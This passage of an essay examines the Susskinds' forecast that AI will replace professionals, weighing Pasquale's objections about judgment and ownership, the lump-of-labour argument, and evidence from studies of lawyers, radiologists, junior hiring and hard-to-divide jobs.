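The argument works well against a doctor who says that only a trained eye can recognise a melanoma. But the Supreme Court system predicts how the judges will rule, and cannot determine how they should. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat AI as a better way of making predictions, and define judgement separately as working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each result would be.

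Pasquale gives a medical example in a later essay, *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. A patient with severe heart failure can have open-heart surgery, with a 10% chance of living 11 more months, or go without it and probably die within three months. A machine might estimate the odds more accurately than any surgeon. The patient still has to decide whether the chance is worth the operation, and another patient with the same odds might reasonably decide differently.

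His review gives an example of a decision that would still require judgment even if all the facts were known. American health insurers can keep premiums down by limiting which doctors their members may use, so they must decide whether it is reasonable to make a patient travel 25 miles to see a gastroenterologist, or 50. Suppose an insurer knew that the 50-mile limit would save every member $60 a year and cause 40 people a year to put off seeing a specialist. Someone would still have to decide whether the saving justifies the delays. A poll of members would not settle it, because most would get the $60 without having to make the long drive.

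Richard Susskind's restatement does not answer the objection in cases where values conflict. People who ask a professional "what should I do?" may be unsure of the facts, what matters most, or both, but his evidence concerns only the facts.

The Susskinds could also reply that professionals have no special authority over values. Regulators and insurers, not gastroenterologists, set travel limits, and the heart patient makes her own choice. Pasquale's examples show that people should make some decisions, but not that those people must be professionals. He would answer that doctors can't tell in advance which appointments will raise a question of values, so taking doctors out of routine care would mean missing some of those questions. Researchers could test this by comparing how often doctors and AI systems notice that a patient's wishes should change the treatment.

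### Which decisions to reserve for people

Both sides would keep some decisions for people. The Susskinds call for a public debate about which ones, and note that American courts already use software to help with parole decisions. In 2018 Richard Susskind struggled to think of any way of working worth keeping for its own sake, but in 2026 he suggested that criminal law might be an exception to his forecast, because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important".

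Pasquale would reserve far more decisions for people. He accuses the Susskinds of treating hard ethical choices as rare, when they occur throughout medicine. Even deciding whether to take a daily aspirin involves weighing a lower risk of heart attack against a risk of stomach bleeding. He also thinks that nobody should lose benefits or go to jail simply because of a computer's output, and that people need an explanation they can understand and challenge.

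If Richard Susskind is right that human supervision will make results worse, reserving a decision for people will cause more errors. Many people would accept those errors in prison sentencing in order to have someone who is responsible, but few would accept them in a tax return. The rule would also have to ensure that people actually make the decisions, because a judge who always accepts the software's recommendation is only formally responsible.

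### Who owns the systems

The Susskinds see "a significant threat" that technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers and put up new barriers. In their 2017 lecture, they described three ways to put expertise online: firms can charge for it, governments and charities can give it away, or people can share it as they do on Wikipedia, where neither the state nor the market controls it. Their hopes in the book for wider access depend heavily on which of these prevails. SCL's reviewer suspected that those hopes were optimistic.

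Pasquale expects companies to keep their data and code secret, so that nobody outside can challenge the results, and calls this "intellectual feudalism". Gardner asks who will design and own the systems, and what people should do when two systems give opposite advice. Richard Susskind predicts that in 2026 and beyond the most successful legal businesses will be those that build AI systems, which suggests that much of the expertise will remain privately owned.

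In *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, an interview with Sandeep Vaheesan, Pasquale proposes that teachers should stand between students and educational AI as doctors do between patients and prescription drugs. A teacher who knows the student could then correct a machine's bad grade. This would give users some protection from the companies that own the systems, but it would also keep the gatekeepers whose cost and scarcity the Susskinds want to escape. A government could instead require the companies to act in their users' interests, as professionals must, but it would need inspectors who understood the systems well enough to tell when a company had broken that duty.

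## Whether automating tasks means fewer professionals

In the medium run, the Susskinds expect professionals to move into new roles, such as knowledge engineer and process analyst. In the long run, they expect the need for human professionals to decline steadily. The professions would then face what John Maynard Keynes in 1930 called "technological unemployment", a lack of work for people because machines do it instead.

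### The lump of labour

Economists' standard reply to such forecasts is that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. When machines make a service cheaper, people often buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else that takes work to produce. Treating the amount of work as fixed is called the "lump of labour fallacy". In his review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale accuses the Susskinds of assuming a fixed amount of legal work, so that lawyers lose whatever work machines take over.

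The Susskinds knew the objection and wrote that "there is no fixed 'lump' of labour". They expect new work to arise, but think that "machines might be better placed than people to undertake" it. Suppose cheap online wills persuade a million more people to make one. Demand for wills then rises, but if software writes all the new ones, solicitors get no extra work. In *A World Without Work*, Daniel Susskind called the mistake of assuming that people will do the new work the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy".

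Pasquale quotes the Susskinds' reply and answers that people might just as well be better placed than machines to do the new tasks. The Susskinds therefore avoid the fallacy, but their argument is incomplete. To support their forecast of a steady decline, they need to show that machines will take on new tasks faster and more cheaply than people can. Recent test results make this more plausible for written work that someone else has already defined. For other work, the law may limit what machines can do, since a system that drafts a flawless court filing still can't sign it where the rules require a lawyer.

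### How much demand would have to grow

A hypothetical law firm handles 100 cases a year, and each case takes 10 hours of its lawyers' time, so the lawyers work 1,000 hours a year. The table shows how many cases the firm would need to keep all its lawyers busy as machines take over more of each case.

| Hours machines take from each case | Hours left for lawyers | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
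| 4 | 6 | about 167 |
| 8 | 2 | 500 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 |

If machines take over a share *s* of the work in each case, the number of cases must rise to 1/(1 − *s*) times what it was to keep professional employment level. Each additional hour automated therefore requires a larger increase in cases than the last. Starting from 100 cases of ten hours each, automating the first four hours requires 67 more cases in total, while automating the ninth hour alone requires another 500. Employment could grow for years as machines improve, and then fall.

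If the firm charges £200 an hour and passes the whole saving on to its clients, the price of a case drops from £2,000 to £400 when machines take over eight of the ten hours. The firm then needs 500 cases, rather than 100, to bring in the same £200,000. All the lawyers keep their jobs only if clients' total spending on lawyers' time stays at least as high as before. That may well happen with employment disputes, because many workers who could not afford £2,000 could afford £400. It is less likely with probate, because a lower price does not increase the number of estates to settle.

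Even a fivefold rise in demand may not keep the firm's lawyers as busy as before. If the 400 new clients use an online service that needs no lawyer, the firm's lawyers still have only the original 100 cases, which take 200 hours. Automation can also create work. If checking the machines' output adds an hour to each case, the firm needs about 333 cases, instead of 500, to keep its lawyers as busy as before. Pasquale and the economists he cites mostly argue that demand will grow and that software will create new legal work. The Susskinds can accept both points and still expect fewer lawyers, provided that machines do most of the added work.

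### What earlier studies found

Pasquale's best historical example comes from the economist James Bessen, who found that software for searching documents in lawsuits had grown into a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s. The software did work that paralegals used to do, yet the number of paralegals "has grown robustly". This may be partly because email increased demand for the work. Nick Abrahams, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, points out in the Law Gazette that lawyers used to search letters and memos for evidence, but may now have to review millions of emails in one case.

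Bank tellers are a similar example. Surden, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Well*, a set of slides for lawyers, notes that the number of tellers in the US rose after banks installed cash machines, partly because tellers did much more than hand out cash. But the number has fallen since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking and no longer needed to visit a branch. Economists can therefore cite the earlier rise as evidence, and the Susskinds can cite the later fall.

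In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) tried to measure what share of lawyers' hours automation could replace. They used invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, and sorted the hours into 13 kinds of work. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review took only 4.1% of the hours, although newspapers had reported that software was replacing large numbers of the lawyers who did it. Legal analysis and strategy took 28.5%, and court appearances and preparation took 13.9%.

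Remus and Levy's "ballpark estimate" put the drop in employment of lawyers at slightly more than 13% if firms automated what they could, according to ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?*. ABA Journal's *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers* adds that they thought five years was a more realistic period, which makes the loss about 2.5% of hours a year. The invented firm above would need only about 115 cases to offset a 13% loss.

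That estimate is now out of date. Legal IT Insider's *Can Robots be Lawyers?* shows that Remus and Levy expected a strong effect only on document review, and a moderate one on another 39.7% of the hours at the largest firms. Neither group included legal writing, which took up 11.4% of the hours and is now often done by language models. The invoices also left out solo lawyers, who make up about 40% of the American profession.

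The estimate also did not test the Susskinds' long-run claim, because Remus and Levy looked only about ten years ahead. They thought it was up to people who predict radical change to explain their reasoning, and complained that pointing to an undefined future "defies proof or refutation". Levy declined to guess when Murphy asked him about the profession in 50 years.

The Susskinds used an older study, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on 70 occupations and applied it to the rest, using nine features of each job, such as how much originality or persuasion it needs. They put 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. Paralegals were in this group, but lawyers had a probability below 4%.

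Pasquale accuses the Susskinds of cherry-picking by quoting the study's alarming figure for tax preparation and ignoring its low figures for surgeons, teachers, clergy and many others. The study assessed whether computers could do a whole occupation within perhaps a decade or two, whereas the Susskinds forecast what will happen to tasks over a longer period. That difference could be a reason to set aside all the figures, including the one for tax preparation, so they had no good reason to use that one and not the others.

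Neither side should rely much on these numbers. Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and left out wages, regulation and public resistance. They also gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but the US had about 1.58 million of them in 2024, more than when the study came out.

### Lawyers, radiologists and accountants

Official US forecasts still show the main professions growing. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs would grow by 4% for lawyers and 5% for accountants and auditors between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expected little or no change for paralegals. These projections are weak evidence against the Susskinds because they rely heavily on past patterns. Frey and Osborne noted that an earlier set of projections allowed for normal technological progress but not for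 breakthroughs.

In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) also think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Most of the shrinking jobs are in office support, sales and transport, and much of the growth is in health care, construction and management.

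Radiology is the best-known case of a forecast that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Abrahams, the number of US radiologists has instead grown by 1.4% a year. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports a persistent shortage of radiologists, with some hospitals and imaging centres more than a month behind. By the time of that report, the American College of Radiology listed more than 500 AI imaging products that American regulators had cleared.

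Hinton was largely right about the technology, but he mistakenly treated reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and discuss results with other doctors. The shortage has other causes too, including an ageing population that needs more scans. Demand therefore kept up with AI over ten years, but AI did not necessarily create the extra demand.

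### Missing jobs and junior staff

The size of a profession changes slowly when hiring changes. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members who each work for 40 years, so it needs 2,500 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If employers take on 20% fewer newcomers, the profession shrinks by only 500 people, or 0.5%, in the first year. Any early effect of AI should therefore be easier to find among beginners than in the profession's total size.

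Broad measures showed little effect on jobs at first. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale studied how the mix of occupations in the US changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should have fallen, but they found broad stability. Such a study could miss a fall in junior hiring within an occupation.

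A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group whose founders include the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, found a larger gap. It compared the number of white-collar jobs with the trend from 2005 to 2019. There were about 31.9 million jobs, while the trend would have led to 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the gap came from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs.

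AI cannot explain the whole gap. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few employers had had time to automate much. The researchers name two other possible causes. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many firms had hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. The gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020, and it covers all office workers, not only professionals.

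Another of the report's findings is better evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. A normal share of 40%, for example, would have fallen to about 37% to 39%. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. Higher interest rates alone would probably have lowered it in other industries too. However, some industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, over-hired in the pandemic, so the comparison does not fully isolate AI's effect.

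Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, offers two more explanations in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. The number of young graduates is growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree. Employers also expect AI to take over many junior jobs soon, and see no reason to train people for them. If the second explanation is right, employers are reducing hiring before AI can do the work, and they may start hiring again if their expectations prove wrong.

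Patience (2026) is more sceptical in *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job Yet*, written for the commercial research firm Futurum. He attributes the slowdown in the US and UK to the economic cycle, and finds an AI effect only at the entry level of the most exposed occupations. That still fits the Burning Glass figures for beginners.

Some junior jobs are changing rather than disappearing. *AI Upends Entry-Level Job Market, Demanding Senior Skills From Day One* describes a study by the accounting firm PwC of more than a billion job adverts in 27 countries. Between 2019 and 2025, adverts for AI-exposed junior roles that asked for skills such as leadership and judgement grew by 35%, while adverts for comparable roles without these requirements fell by 10%. This looks like the redeployment the Susskinds expected, although employers with plenty of applicants may simply be asking for more.

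Young graduates who find work still often enter the professions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 42.1% of employed American graduates aged 22 to 27 are in professional and related jobs, compared with 34.8% of employed graduates of all ages. But the pressure on professional work has affected pay in consulting, one of the Susskinds' eight fields. Semafor's *AI set to transform white-collar jobs, report finds* (2025) reports that McKinsey and BCG have frozen starting salaries.

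### Jobs that are hard to take apart

In *Messy Jobs* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu give a reason to expect many professional jobs to last. They rank work by how hard it is to define in advance and divide into parts. Their example of a simple job, quoted in Petrilli's *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling* (2026), is filing a client's taxes, where the documents arrive by email and someone follows rules to fill out a form. Running a factory is at the other extreme, because its many tasks affect each other and often involve conflict between people. The economists expect machines to take over single routine tasks, and even bundles of them, but not "tight bundles" like running a factory.

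One objection to decomposition is that a person doing one part of a case may need knowledge gained from doing another. A solicitor who has read every document herself may notice in a negotiation that the other side is bluffing. If software read the documents, she has to learn what they say some other way. Where this is hard, a firm may keep one person on the whole case even though a machine could do half of the tasks.

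The argument is much stronger for some professionals than for others, and the three economists themselves say it offers little reassurance to tax preparers. It may also overestimate how messy work will remain, since many meetings are needed only because many people share the work, and a smaller team would need fewer. And clients can stop using a professional even if nobody has divided the job into separate tasks, as Americans do when they prepare their own tax returns online.

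### What the authors now predict

Richard Susskind has become more specific about dates. In a *Times* article quoted by Abrahams, he wrote that "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035" if most leaders of AI companies are right about the speed of progress. Abrahams replied that Susskind had published *The End of Lawyers?* nearly 17 years earlier, and there were now more lawyers than ever. Abrahams expects cheaper advice to bring in people who currently go without, as it did at Lawpath, an online legal service he co-founded that has had more than 500,000 clients. Lawpath's customers showed little interest in a service with no lawyers, so the company sells a mixture of software and human advice.

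Susskind's forecast is conditional only on how fast the technology improves. Clients, courts and regulators would also have to accept machines by 2035, and the Susskinds reported in 2022 that the professions were slow to adopt the technology they already had. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle to his long-run forecast. Rose reports that Susskind expects AI to allow people who are not lawyers to handle their own legal affairs, and they need not wait for law firms to change. For now, Susskind thinks many elite firms privately see AI as a way to increase profits while keeping their traditional structure.

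His forecast for the early 2030s, which he gives as his answer "if pinned down", has a weaker condition. He expects most systems to work without human supervision by then. His strongest statements depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that seem as capable as people at every task that needs human cognitive skills. If AGI arrives, he finds it "not at all clear what unique value conventional lawyers would contribute", though clients might still want the finest lawyers in critical situations.

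Daniel Susskind sounded more optimistic in a speech to a human resources conference, which UNLEASH reported in *There are going to be lots of jobs for people to do* (2025). He said the challenge was that the jobs would "look quite different". Technology may displace people from some tasks, he said, but it makes others more valuable.

Daniel Susskind's book *What Should My Children Do?* (2026) is less reassuring. According to Murnane's *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI* (2026), he argues that AGI could replace people in a wide range of occupations, including those that now employ mostly graduates, and that jobs could become much scarcer. He tells parents not to look for "future-proof skills". Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* summarises his alternative as making sure children master the basics. Murnane, an economist, calls the evidence so far mixed. AI has reduced demand for workers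 in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping, but has raised it in engineering and data science.

Father and son differ mostly in the period and the kind of work they are discussing. "Lots of jobs" refers to the redeployment that both expected first, while the scarcity comes later, if AGI arrives. Richard is also writing about lawyers and Daniel about work in general, and an economy could have plenty of jobs for carers and builders but very few for solicitors.

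Richard and Daniel Susskind disagree about how much work people will keep because clients want a person to do it. Richard suggests criminal law as a possible exception to automation, but expects even family law to rely on systems that detect and express emotions. Daniel thinks that under AGI, care work, teaching, nursing and the arts could become more valuable because they offer "the involvement of a human being", which no machine can supply. His view is hard to reconcile with the 2015 book, which predicted that teaching and other professions would decline and argued that people who value personal contact confuse means with ends.
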